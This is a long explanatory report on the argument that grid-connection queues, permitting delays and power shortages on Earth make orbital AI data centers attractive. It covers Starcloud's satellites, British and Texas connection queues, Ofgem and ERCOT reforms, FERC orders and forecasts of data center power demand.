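# Grid Power, Permits and Local Opposition as the Case for Orbital AI Data Centers in 2026

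## The claim, and what a data center needs before it can run

An orbital data center is a group of computers, on one or more satellites, that runs on its own solar panels and does work that data centers on the ground would otherwise do. SpaceX, Google, Blue Origin and the startup Starcloud plan to build them. Tokos wrote in *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk* (2026) that technology leaders pitch orbit as an answer to the grid limits and community backlash that hold back AI data centers on the ground.

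In August 2026, Ezra Feilden, Starcloud's chief technology officer, summarized the argument at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, by saying that deploying in space is getting easier while deploying on the ground is getting harder. The audience was commercial; *Ai4 2026*, Baxtel's event listing, describes a three-day conference at the Venetian on how companies use AI, with more than 12,000 people expected.

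Feilden had made the second half of the claim two years earlier, when Starcloud was still called Lumen Orbit. In the September 2024 white paper *Why we should train AI in space*, Feilden, Oltean and Johnston wrote that Western utilities, "hampered by planning restrictions", could not change at the pace and scale that AI would need. The company held this view before most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 existed, which doesn't make it wrong but is a reason to check the evidence separately.

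"The biggest constraint for data centers on Earth today is energy," Philip Johnston, Starcloud's chief executive, said in McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space*, an interview from May 2026. More exactly, he said, the constraint is the ability to build new energy infrastructure fast enough. In some regions, even a fairly simple solar farm can face years of permitting and local obstacles. A month earlier, in an NPR report that ran as Michigan Public's *Big tech's next move is to put data centers in space* (2026), Johnston said AI companies were running out of places for new energy projects. He predicted that in six months, or by October 2026, they would "just be leaving chips in warehouses" for lack of electricity. The forecast is hard to check because Johnston didn't say how many chips or whose, so either a few idle racks at one company or an industry-wide glut would satisfy it.

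Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, predicted on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026 that orbit would become "by far the cheapest" place for AI within two and a half to three years, according to R&D World. Patel objected that energy makes up only 10 to 15% of a data center's lifetime cost. Processors make up most of the rest, and they are harder to service in orbit. Musk answered that electricity output outside China is roughly flat while chip output is climbing.

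That answer moves the argument from the price of power to its availability. Saving a tenth of the power bill is a weak reason to put servers where no technician can reach them if a developer can buy power on the ground. The size of the saving hardly matters, though, when nobody will deliver that power for years at any price. The case for orbit based on grids and permits therefore depends on how long it actually takes to get power and permits on the ground.

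Musk's timetable is disputed. Fortune (2026) reported his prediction that in five years SpaceX would launch more AI computing each year than the cumulative total on Earth. According to the headline of a second Fortune article that month (2026), the power shortage is real but relief from space is decades away. Olivier de Weck, a professor of astronautics at MIT, told NPR that a 100-megawatt data center in orbit is feasible, but "not next year and certainly not in three years". SpaceX's own filing for its June 2026 share offering listed orbital computing among the main risks and warned that it "may not achieve commercial viability", according to TechTarget's *When orbital AI data centers become business reality*. On November 25 the US government authorized SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites for the plan, according to Digital Journal's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital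 data-center satellites* (2026).

### What Starcloud has flown and what it sells

Starcloud gains if investors and customers believe Feilden, who started the company with Johnston and Adi Oltean in 2024. In March 2026 it raised $170 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion, according to the Milken Institute's speaker biography *Philip Johnston*. On August 21, about two weeks after Ai4, it announced another $250 million at a valuation of $2.3 billion, with the chipmaker Nvidia among the new backers. Dina (2026) reported in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* that this brought the total to $450 million.

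Starcloud has flown one satellite for its orbital data centers, Starcloud-1, which launched in November 2025. *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space* (O'Callaghan, 2026) describes it as the size of a small fridge. It carried an Nvidia H100, the kind of graphics processor (GPU) used in AI data centers on the ground. Johnston says there were five GPUs aboard, but most accounts mention only the H100. Starcloud used the satellite to train a small language model and to run a version of Google's Gemini. Both were firsts in space, and they show that a commercial chip can work there. Johnston told McKinsey, however, that calling the satellite a data center is a stretch.

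Starcloud's next launch has been delayed. In April Johnston told NPR that a second spacecraft would launch in October 2026. In May he told McKinsey it was about a year off, and by August the plan was to launch two Starcloud-2 satellites in 2027, paying for space on shared rockets. A larger model, Starcloud-3, should follow in 2028, though Johnston says it could be 2029 or 2030. Starcloud also has a prototype due to fly to lunar orbit in 2028 on a spacecraft from the company Firefly, as Boyle reported in *Starcloud's AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit* (2026). A delay of some months is common in spaceflight and is weak evidence about the long run, but this one came while, by Feilden's account, deploying in space was getting easier.

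Johnston says Starcloud can rent out GPU time as a cloud provider, or act as a landlord that supplies power, cooling and a data link to customers who choose their own chips. His intended customers are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest computing fleets, and newer firms that rent out AI chips. Most of the work would be inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests.

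In the near term, though, Starcloud expects to sell mostly to operators of other spacecraft, who pay more than customers on the ground. These operators need computing in orbit, for example to analyze images from Earth-observation satellites, and would need it even if every ground project had power. Starcloud's first sales will therefore be weak evidence of a power shortage on the ground.

### Kilowatts, megawatts and gigawatts

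A watt measures how fast something uses or produces energy. A kilowatt is a thousand watts, a megawatt is a thousand kilowatts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. American homes draw a little over one kilowatt each, averaged over a year, and a large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. A kilowatt-hour is the energy one kilowatt delivers in an hour, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours.

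The steps between these units are easy to read past, and much of the talk about orbital computing slides across them.

| | Power | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-1 | about 1 kilowatt | launched November 2025 | McKinsey |
| One Starcloud-2 satellite | 8 kilowatts | booked for 2027 | Dina |
| International Space Station | about 100 kilowatts on average | in orbit | Michigan Public |
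| One Starcloud-3 satellite | about 200 kilowatts | planned for 2028 or later | McKinsey |
| IAD1, a data center in Ashburn, Virginia | about 13 megawatts | running | Michigan Public |
| Starcloud's full plan of 88,000 satellites | about 20 gigawatts | proposed | McKinsey |

The Ashburn building is fairly ordinary, and it draws 130 times the power that the space station's panels produce. Deutscher (2026), in *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit*, compared the power use of a 200-kilowatt satellite to that of a few dozen homes, and the power use of the largest campuses under construction to that of several million. The first figure is too low, since 200 kilowatts would supply well over a hundred average American homes, but the campuses would still use far more power than the satellite.

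### The order in which a project needs things

A data center developer on Earth needs land, permits, power, equipment and chips, in roughly that order. Land comes first, often as an option to buy, because utilities are reluctant to study a connection for a site the developer doesn't control. The developer then seeks zoning approval and environmental permits from local and state authorities, and at about the same time asks for a grid connection (interconnection, in American usage), the physical link and contract that let a site draw a stated amount of power from the network. A data center usually counts as a large load, a single customer whose demand, often tens of megawatts or more, is big enough to need its own study. In that study, the network operator determines whether its lines and substations can carry the load, and what it must build if they can't. Transformers, switchgear, backup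 generators and cooling plant come next. Chips come last because they cost the most and lose value while idle.

In practice these steps overlap, and the site opens when the slowest of them is done. Developers therefore watch the "time to power", the time from requesting electricity to the day the site can draw it. If a grid connection takes four years and a zoning decision takes one, and the two run in parallel, a second year of zoning hearings would add almost no delay, but a refusal would end the project. "Harder" can mean slower, more expensive or more likely to fail, and a step that gets harder in one of these ways may not delay the opening.

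An orbital data center doesn't need land, local permits or a grid connection, but it does need a satellite, a radio license and a rocket. Its solar panels make electricity a few meters from the chips that use it, so there is no power line to build and no utility to wait for. TechTarget adds that a satellite avoids the multiyear local permitting that delays many ground projects. Both kinds of data center need chips, so a chip shortage would hold up both. The warehouses Johnston describes would fill only if chips arrived faster than power.

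Data centers need cooling in orbit as well as on the ground, but in a different form. Deutscher relayed Starcloud's claim that orbital clusters don't need the complicated cooling systems used on the ground. But Johnston himself explained to McKinsey that a vacuum has no air to carry heat away, so a satellite has to pump coolant past its chips and out to large panels that radiate the heat as infrared light. These radiators are in addition to the solar panels, which might cover several tennis courts for one Starcloud-3.

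### How much more a solar panel yields in orbit

Most satellites in low orbit pass through the Earth's shadow each time they circle the planet, and a solar-powered satellite would need batteries then. Starcloud plans to avoid this by using a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, a near-polar path that follows the line between day and night. A satellite in this orbit is in sunlight almost all the time.

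Musk says a solar panel in space produces about five times as much electricity as one on the ground. Johnston puts it at about eight times per square meter. STL Partners' *Can orbital data centres overcome terrestrial constraints?* attributes the same figure to Google, as an upper limit for a suitable orbit. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* says Google has also chosen the dawn-dusk orbit for Project Suncatcher, its own plan to put AI chips on satellites.

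The gap between five and eight probably comes from comparing orbit with different ground panels. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter. Manufacturers rate their panels at 1,000, which is close to full midday sun at the surface. Night, cloud and low sun reduce a ground panel's average output over a year to a fraction of its rating, called the capacity factor. The advantage of orbit is about 1.36 divided by that fraction. A fixed panel in a middling climate might average 17% of its rating, which gives eight. A desert panel that tracks the sun might average 27%, which gives five.

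Eight times the energy per panel is a fair estimate against an average site on the ground, and five times against a good one, which a developer free to choose would pick. Both figures leave out the cost of launching the panel and compare orbit only with solar power on the ground, although most data centers there draw from a grid supplied by many kinds of power plant. A developer on Earth can also get five times the output by buying five panels, plus batteries for the night, if land and a permit are available.

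The ratio has no bearing on Feilden's trends, either. Weather and geometry determine it, and it was the same in 2015, when Fortune was already asking what would happen if someone put servers in space. The demand for power on the ground has changed since then.

### The demand behind the squeeze

The world's data centers used 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of all consumption, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose figures most of this debate relies on. TechTarget, citing later IEA work, reports that they used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more, and that electricity use by AI-focused data centers grew by half. The IEA expects the total to reach about 950 TWh by 2030.

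Over a year, 485 TWh is a constant draw of about 55 gigawatts, and 950 TWh is about 108 gigawatts. The projection therefore implies about 53 gigawatts of extra round-the-clock supply in five years. That is growth of around 14% a year, a little slower than in 2025. The two satellites Starcloud has booked would supply 16 kilowatts, and all 88,000 of its satellites, running continuously, would cover somewhat more than a third of the increase.

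Even 950 TWh is only about 3.5% of the electricity the world consumed in 2024, so these totals don't by themselves show a shortage. The strain comes from how quickly demand is growing and how concentrated it is. Data centers cluster in places such as northern Virginia, where one local network has to absorb growth that would be minor if spread over a continent. Projections of consumption also leave out the data centers that developers wanted to build but couldn't.

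### Two trends and a level

Feilden's sentence joins two trends, one rising and one falling. Together they don't show that orbit is now the easier place to build, or soon will be, though a listener will naturally infer this. Building in orbit could still be much harder than building on the ground, and the gap could be closing slowly.

Getting from the trends to the conclusion requires knowing how large the gap between the two options is today and how fast it is closing. Suppose bringing one megawatt of computing into service now takes D years longer in orbit than on the ground. If the time needed grows by *a* years each year on the ground and shrinks by *b* years each year in orbit, the two times will be equal after D / (*a* + *b*) years. With invented numbers, if orbit takes ten years and the ground three, and the ground time grows by three months a year while the orbital time shrinks by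 nine, they will be equal in seven years. At half those rates, it would take fourteen. Feilden's claim gives the signs of *a* and *b*, but no values for *a*, *b* or D.

In *Greetings, Earthlings*, an interview on the site of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Johnston argued that each additional data center costs more on Earth, where energy and land are running short, and less in space, where launches are getting cheaper. That is a plausible reason to expect the trends to last, but scarcity on Earth also gives people a financial reason to build power plants, speed up permits or install generators on site, and these responses can flatten or reverse the trend there.

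An orbital data center has to beat the best site on the ground that a developer can still get, and a company that can't build in Ashburn will look at Texas or the Gulf before it considers orbit. Johnston partly concedes this. He told McKinsey that in parts of the world where energy and land are less scarce, orbit has other advantages, such as steady sunlight with no need for batteries.

Even Johnston says that orbital data centers are generally more expensive today, mostly because of launch. Whether they are faster to set up depends heavily on how much power the customer wants. If its bookings hold, Starcloud will have put about 17 kilowatts into orbit by the end of 2027, roughly three years after it was founded. A developer who waited ten years for a single 100-megawatt grid connection would get nearly 6,000 times as much power. Five hundred satellites of 200 kilowatts each would match that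 connection, and SpaceX plans to start mass production of a satellite of about that size as soon as the end of 2027.

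## Waiting for a grid connection

Ten years is near the upper end of waits for a grid connection, and most developers wait less. A project goes through an application, a network study, cost assignment, a contract and construction before it is switched on. It can stall at any of these steps, and much of the crowding in the early ones comes from projects that are unlikely to be built.

### From application to switch-on

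High-voltage transmission lines carry electricity across a region, and lower-voltage distribution lines take it from there to most customers. In Britain, the developer of a large site applies for a grid connection through the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public corporation that runs the transmission system. The developer of a smaller site applies to the company that owns the local distribution network. In most of the US, a developer applies to its utility, which works with a regional grid operator such as PJM, whose territory includes Virginia, or ERCOT, which covers most of Texas. PNNL, a US national laboratory, wrote that the lack of a standard way to manage connection queues adds to uncertainty for regulators, developers and utilities.

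The application gives the site's location, the megawatts it needs and the date it wants them. Applying is cheap. In Britain, the fee has traditionally covered little more than studies and paperwork, according to *Curate* (2026), a consultation paper from the energy regulator Ofgem. Many projects then stall for a long time because the developer has no customer yet or is still trying to get planning permission.

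Engineers then add the new load to a computer model of the network and check whether it would overload any lines or transformers, including when another piece of equipment has failed. Projects stall at this step because there are too many of them. Until mid-2026, engineers in Texas studied every load of 75 megawatts or more one at a time, in order of arrival, according to the independent tracker LLI Radar's *PGRR145 / NPRR1325 · the batch study process*. Texas had designed that process for 40 to 50 projects but then received 225 new requests, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*.

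If the study calls for new equipment, the developer normally pays for any line or substation that serves only its own site. Reinforcements deeper in the network also help other customers, so who should pay for them is easier to dispute. *Large Load Reform*, a July 2026 review of American grid operators by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that utilities spread such costs across all ratepayers, including people who never use the new equipment. A developer whose share is higher than expected may shrink or withdraw its project, and either can force engineers to redo other projects' studies.

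The contract gives the developer a right to draw power, based on the study's result. NESO now makes two kinds of offer, according to *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026), published in a newsletter for building contractors. A "Gate 2" offer is firm and has a date, while a "Gate 1" offer is indicative and has none. Developers often hesitate at this point, because the company that will use the computers wants a power date before it commits and the developer wants a customer before it spends. Clinton Hasell of Kao Data, a British data center operator, told Parliament in April 2026 that a 36-megawatt building costs his company £500 million before anyone installs a computer, and that the customer may sign only in the last 12 to 18 months before opening.

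Building grid upgrades usually takes longest. A hyperscale data center takes 18 to 24 months to build, but high-voltage transmission upgrades often take 7 to 10 years to plan, approve and construct, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. Shortages of transformers and other equipment can cause further delays.

Data centers increase their power use gradually after they connect to the grid. In Britain, they take an average of seven years to reach their expected demand, NESO told Parliament's Environmental Audit Committee, citing the industry.

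### How a stalled project delays the ones behind it

In a hypothetical case, a substation has 300 megawatts to spare. Project A, first in line, has asked for 250, and project B has asked for 200. The engineers who study B have to assume that A will use all 250, which leaves 50 for B. They tell B to wait six years for a new line and transformer.

If project A has no customer and withdraws after three years, project B has waited three years unnecessarily, since the substation could have served it from the start. Engineers still have to study B again before it can connect, and B may already have paid toward an upgrade it no longer needs. If project C was also counting on that upgrade, its study is now wrong too.

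The UK Government's March consultation, *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (2026), describes the same effect. Handling applications first-come, first-served worked when there were few of them, but as they multiplied, slow or stalled projects held up viable ones. The government ranks this among the biggest obstacles to its goals for economic growth and decarbonization, along with supply chain problems and the time it takes to build network infrastructure.

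An early place in the queue is valuable enough that developers reuse old connection requests made for other projects. Between May 2024 and August 2025, developers switched at least 9 gigawatts of requests in Britain's transmission queue from batteries to data centers, according to Ofgem.

### The size of the queues

Britain's queue for all kinds of demand grew from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025, when NESO closed the transmission queue to new applications. Peak demand in Great Britain is about 45 gigawatts. By the government's count, 96 gigawatts were waiting at transmission level, up 460% in six months, and 29 gigawatts at distribution level, up from 24.

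Counts of the data centers waiting for a connection differ because they cover different parts of the network. The government's figure of about 140 data centers and 50 gigawatts is based on a call for information by NESO and excludes the distribution networks. Ofgem's July 2026 count covers both transmission and distribution, and totals about 315 projects and 73 gigawatts. By December Ofgem had identified 373 projects and 75.8 gigawatts, as the campaign group Foxglove reported (Campbell, 2026, *Data centre electricity requests reach 150% of UK peak demand, regulator finds*). The transmission queue has been closed since mid-2025, so part of that last rise probably reflects fuller records.

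These projects are also far larger than the data centers Britain has been building. The average British data center had a 12-megawatt connection in 2025, by NESO's figures, while the average request in the December queue is for about 200 megawatts. Forty projects of 500 megawatts or more make up 43% of the capacity in Ofgem's July count. Building everything in that count would cost about £693 billion, roughly 23% of annual GDP.

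In 2025, NESO forecast that Britain would have 5.2 gigawatts of data centers connected in 2030, within a range of 3.7 to 6.3. About 2 gigawatts are connected today, according to *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026), so the forecast implies about 3 gigawatts of growth. Campbell reported that network companies have scheduled 8.2 gigawatts to connect by 2030. That is well over twice the growth NESO expected, though NESO may raise its forecast.

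Texas has a much bigger queue. ERCOT had 63 gigawatts of large-load requests at the end of 2024 and about 226 by November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. In April 2026 the total was 445.8 gigawatts, more than five times the Texas grid's record demand. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* breaks that total down by stage.

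| Stage in Texas, April 2026 | Gigawatts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Met ERCOT's Section 9.5 planning requirements | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to switch on, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |

The headline total includes all five stages, so the "queue" includes sites that already have power. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) counts each operating site at its highest power draw so far, which leaves out any capacity it has not yet used. Nearly 90% of the requests come from data centers, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More* (2026).

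The figures for Virginia and the wider PJM region are less reliable. Developers there apply to individual utilities, so adding up the utilities' lists would double-count any project that applied to two of them. Dominion Energy, which serves most of northern Virginia, was preparing for about 70 gigawatts of large-load requests in that area alone, according to *Power and grid*, an online compilation of press reports. That second-hand figure from 2025 is best read as a rough indication of scale.

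### Duplicate and speculative requests

In an example from the IET's *Data centres face hefty fees to secure connections*, a developer that wants one 500-megawatt data center in Britain may apply for connections at five locations because it expects planning refusals at several of them.

Suppose ten developers each want to build one 500-megawatt data center. If each applies once, the queue holds 10 requests totaling 5 gigawatts. If each applies at five sites, it holds 50 requests totaling 25 gigawatts, although nobody plans to build anything more. If twenty landowners also each request 200 megawatts, hoping to sell their fields with a connection attached, the queue reaches 70 requests and 29 gigawatts. Engineers who can study twenty requests a year would need three and a half years to finish, instead of six months for the original ten. If all ten developers build their data centers and no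 landowner finds a buyer, 83% of the requested capacity will never supply any power.

Both kinds of request make sense for the people who file them. Land is worth much more with planning permission and a grid connection, and Ofgem describes firms that assemble such sites to sell. Such a firm may need to sell only one site from its portfolio to make a good return. A place in the queue costs little and gives its holder the option to build, with no obligation. Consumers bear the cost, because network companies plan lines for demand that may never appear.

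Nobody knows how much of the queue is speculative. The 72% of Texas requests with no study suggests an upper limit at best, because that group would also include serious projects that applied recently. ABC13 reported that ERCOT's preliminary forecast in April 2026 put peak demand in 2032 at about 368 gigawatts, compared with a record of 85.5 gigawatts. Large loads made up more than 250 gigawatts of the forecast. It isn't believable that the grid will quadruple in six years, so much of that demand must be duplicate, speculative or badly timed.

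A fast-growing queue is therefore weak evidence that real demand exceeds what the grid can supply. But even requests that lead nowhere do harm by taking up engineers' time and reserving capacity.

### How long developers wait

Waiting times are better evidence than queue sizes, but published figures mix averages, ranges and worst cases. The main British figures come from the hearing where Hasell spoke, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Matthew Evans of techUK, the technology industry's trade association, and Hugh Milward of Microsoft also gave evidence. For the US, the property consultancy JLL has published an average wait for primary markets, the largest established clusters of data centers. MarketScale's *$1.1 trillion in grid investment and AI data centers* (2026), a trade press report, gives the longest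 wait.

| Where | Wait | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, most operators | 3 to 8 years | range | Business and Trade Committee |
| Britain, some Kao Data sites | up to 15 years | extreme | Business and Trade Committee |
| Kao Data's campus in Harlow | until 2037 | one quoted date | Business and Trade Committee |
| Microsoft's site in northern England | until 2033 | one planned date | Business and Trade Committee |
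| Primary markets | over 4 years | mean | JLL |
| Slowest US regions | up to 7 years | extreme | Majkut and colleagues |
| Loudoun County, Virginia, in 2024 | 4 to 7 years | range | *Power and grid* |
| Northern Virginia | up to 14 years | extreme | MarketScale |

Only the grid is holding up the Harlow project. Kao Data has the land and planning permission, and part of the campus is already built. UK Power Networks, the local distribution company, quoted 2037 for the next tranche of power, eleven years after the hearing. Hasell said the date might move forward in NESO's review of the queue and that he expected to hear within three to six months.

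Microsoft's site would face a similar gap. Milward said the company couldn't switch it on before 2033 even if it finished building within 18 months, so the data center would stand idle for about five years. City AM's *UK’s data centre ambitions threatened by grid red tape* reported that any big new project would have to wait until at least 2037, so developers were holding back planning applications.

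Connection dates also slip after a developer has planned around them. Evans described a site near London whose connection slipped by more than ten years. He called that case extreme but said that slips happen regularly. All three witnesses represented companies that want faster connections, so their worst cases deserve some caution. The range of three to eight years is more useful, though Evans didn't say how techUK arrived at it.

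The extreme American figures are hard to use as estimates of the wait for a grid connection. Majkut and colleagues measured the time until a facility comes online, which can include more than the grid, and they didn't explain how they arrived at seven years. MarketScale's figure of fourteen years is twice the top of the range Dominion disclosed for Loudoun County, the center of the northern Virginia cluster. It may come from one unusual request or a more recent quotation.

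JLL's mean comes closest to the wait a typical developer in a crowded market can expect. The wait is just over four years and construction takes two years or less, so a finished building would go without grid power for more than two years unless the developer started construction later. That delay is serious but much shorter than the decade or more in the headlines. A developer can also look outside the primary markets, to which JLL's average doesn't apply.

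### Fees and milestones in Britain

Britain first reformed the grid queue for power stations and batteries. Its "first ready and needed, first connected" process cut the queue from more than 700 gigawatts of generation and storage projects to 283 gigawatts with a path to a firm offer. The process did much less to shorten the queue for large electricity users. Anthony at GridteamAI explained that Ofgem treated these users as needed by default and asked them only to show that they were ready. That left 98.5 gigawatts of demand in line for firm offers, more than twice Britain's peak demand.

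In July 2026 Ofgem proposed two measures for data centers. The first is a commitment fee for projects above 40 megawatts, of 2.5% to 7.5% of an average data center's construction cost, or £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt. A developer would have to put up security for the whole fee when it accepted a firm offer, and would get it back when the data center was switched on. It would lose the money if it abandoned the project, and would also have to pay if it reduced the capacity. The second measure is a set of milestones at which the developer must show that it has a credible customer, has ordered electrical equipment with long delivery times, and has the finance and skill to finish. A project that misses a milestone could lose its place in the queue. Ofgem wants both measures to cover projects already in the queue.

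The lowest fee would be about £119 million per site for the developer with five 500-megawatt applications. Giving up four of the five after accepting firm offers would cost it £475 million, or 10% of the cost of building the data center it keeps. At the highest fee, it would cost 30% of that building cost. Few developers would hedge on those terms, so most of the duplicates in the worked example would disappear.

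The fee would also affect genuine projects. Under these terms, a developer with a firm date in 2037 might have to maintain its security for eleven years because of a delay it didn't cause. Frontier Economics' *Datacentre connections* (2026) accepts that speculative projects are a problem but warns that the fee risks creating another. Its subtitle, "Of babies and bathwater?", suggests the consultancy fears losing genuine projects along with speculative ones. When Ofgem first asked, 63% of respondents favored some kind of fee, but only 18 of them supported the lump-sum design it later chose, while 31 and 36 backed the two main alternatives.

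The consultation closed on September 16, and decisions are due later in 2026, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (Whiter, in *Demand Connections Reform*). Separately, the government wants NESO to reserve capacity for projects it considers strategic and to give them the capacity that other projects release. These strategic projects include "AI Growth Zones", the government's designated sites for large AI data centers. The plan would speed up the chosen projects, but it can't add capacity to a full line, and some other projects could wait longer.

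### Batch studies in Texas

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has stopped studying large loads one by one. Under rules that the state's utility commission approved on June 18, 2026, it will study all qualifying loads in a single group called Batch Zero, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026). Studying projects together lets engineers plan one set of upgrades for all of them and makes it less likely that one project's departure will set off a chain of new studies.

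Applicants also have to post security of $50,000 per megawatt, according to the energy data company Enverus. Ofgem's lowest proposed fee is several times higher. Enverus estimated that 55 projects totaling 21.7 gigawatts would get into Batch Zero, about 5% of the capacity in the April queue. If that is right, most of the queue will have to wait for a later batch or leave.

ERCOT planned to publish the results, including each project's allocation of megawatts, in April 2027. Each developer would then sign an agreement and make financial commitments to turn its allocation into a firm right. Preparation of the next batch might start in June. But on August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT to verify data center projects before any of them went further. ERCOT then held back notices it had planned to send, according to its *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026), and by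 September it was asking applicants detailed questions. Verification should remove some weak projects but delay sound ones, and the April date may no longer hold.

### What the federal regulator decided

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees transmission between states, but most of the Texas grid is outside its authority. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to write rules that would speed up connections for loads above 20 megawatts. Wright wanted final action by April 2026, according to the Compute Law Blog. FERC issued an order that month saying it intended to act, and did so on June 18.

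It didn't write a single national rule. Instead it issued separate orders to the six regional grid operators under its authority, which together serve nearly two-thirds of US electricity demand. Each had 60 days to show that its tariff, the rulebook of terms and prices for using the network, meets five criteria:

1. The operator studies large loads quickly and considers technologies that could avoid a new line.
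2. Other customers don't pay for upgrades that a large load causes.
3. Clear terms exist for data centers with power plants on or beside the site.
4. Customers who agree to cut their draw can get a service that reflects this.
5. The operator has a fast way to study new power plants that would serve a large load nearby.

Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) compares this approach with FERC's earlier reform of connections for power plants, when the commission prescribed standard wording for everyone and litigation followed. The law firm thinks separate orders can produce acceptable terms with less litigation. These orders also shift the burden of proof to the operators, but the rules will still vary by region.

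Majkut and colleagues compared the six operators' existing policies with the five criteria and judged them plausibly sufficient in only 6 of 30 cases. They found that no operator was likely to meet all five criteria, and they expect piecemeal changes over several years. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the central US, did best. CSIS's *From Bottlenecks to Breakthroughs* reports that SPP had proposed to connect new loads in months if their owners agreed to lose power first in an emergency. MISO, the operator for much of the Midwest, announced a separate fast study process in July, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*.

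All six operators reported their plans to FERC on July 20 and had to file full responses by August 17, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026). Even where FERC's orders apply, states and utilities decide how to recover the cost of new infrastructure from customers, and faster studies don't shorten the time it takes to build a transmission line.

### Whether the waits are getting longer

Loudoun County offers the best direct comparison. *Power and grid*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Dominion disclosed in 2024 that the typical wait to connect a new large load had risen from three years to between four and seven, and blamed limits on the high-voltage lines into Ashburn. That fits Feilden's claim that deploying on the ground is getting harder, but Loudoun is the most crowded data center market in the US, where a slowdown would show up first.

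British evidence also supports this, but it doesn't include a clear before-and-after figure. Anthony at GridteamAI reported from Ofgem's figures that NESO had promised protected connection dates to 340 advanced projects of all kinds, and that 210 of them face a change to the date or the connection point. NESO had planned to send all its firm offers by the end of September 2026, but the last are now due in March 2027. The National Audit Office found that 50 of 56 major grid upgrades would finish later than their optimal dates. It also found that the government, Ofgem and NESO weren't yet tracking whether connections were getting faster.

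Without that record, waits have to be estimated from quoted connection dates. A quoted date will be too late if most of the speculative projects ahead in the queue drop out, and too early if grid upgrades are delayed. Completed connections are more reliable evidence but may be out of date, since a site that got power this year probably joined the queue several years ago.

Quoted waits have very probably lengthened in the crowded hubs through 2026. The evidence is thinner for the US or Britain as a whole, and queue growth is not a reliable sign of longer waits because so much of it may be duplicate requests. None of the 2026 reforms has yet produced a measured fall in waiting times. They could do so fairly soon where projects that will never be built are holding existing capacity, as in the example of the invented substation. Where the lines are full, a data center still has to wait for new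 ones. A transmission upgrade that starts in 2027 and takes the usual 7 to 10 years will begin carrying power between 2034 and 2037.

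## Too few power plants, lines and transformers

Clearing speculative projects out of a connection queue frees existing capacity but doesn't add any. In much of the US, demand is growing faster than developers and utilities can build power plants and lines, and manufacturers have long backlogs for some of the equipment.

### Forecast demand and planned supply

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the grid and publishes a ten-year assessment every year. In its 2025 assessment, released in January 2026, NERC projected that summer peak demand would grow by 224 gigawatts in ten years, up from the 132 it had projected a year earlier, according to Power Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*. New data centers account for most of the increase, Utility Dive reported, and PJM, ERCOT,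 MISO and parts of the Pacific Northwest all face a high risk of running short of reserves. Robb (2026) testified for NERC in March that 13 of its 23 assessment areas face supply problems over the decade. Most of the new supply due in the next five years is solar farms and batteries, which grid operators can't count on to deliver their full rated output on a winter evening.

Forecasts for data centers alone vary widely. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers used 176 TWh in 2023 and would use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, converted those figures to a constant draw of about 20 gigawatts in 2023 and 37 to 66 in 2028. The US would therefore have to add between 3.4 and 9.2 gigawatts of delivered power a year for data centers. If utilities build for the low figure and demand reaches the high one, they will be 29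 gigawatts short. If they build for the high figure and demand only reaches the low one, customers may pay for unneeded plants and lines.

Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026) argued in *Review of NERC’s 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* that NERC's outlook is too gloomy, and that a fuller count of new plants, imports from neighboring regions and likely demand would show less risk. They wrote for the Sierra Club, Earthjustice and two other environmental groups, which have a stake in how many gas plants get built. A later NERC assessment partly supports their doubts about demand. Several areas lowered their forecasts because large loads were connecting more slowly than requested, according to Foley & Lardner's *The Power Grid Passed Its Report Card but Read the Fine Print*. Expected peak demand across all areas still rose by more than 11 gigawatts.

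PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., is the best-documented case. It expects its summer peak to rise from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 in 2030, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator. Data centers account for about 30 of the 32 gigawatts of growth that PJM projected between 2024 and 2030. In summer 2025, large loads were 12% above PJM's forecast in Dominion's territory and 14% above it around Chicago, but in three other zones the forecast loads never appeared.

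### How a capacity auction works

Some power plants run only on the hottest and coldest days, and may not earn enough then to stay open. PJM therefore pays plants to be available when demand peaks, at a capacity price it sets by auction.

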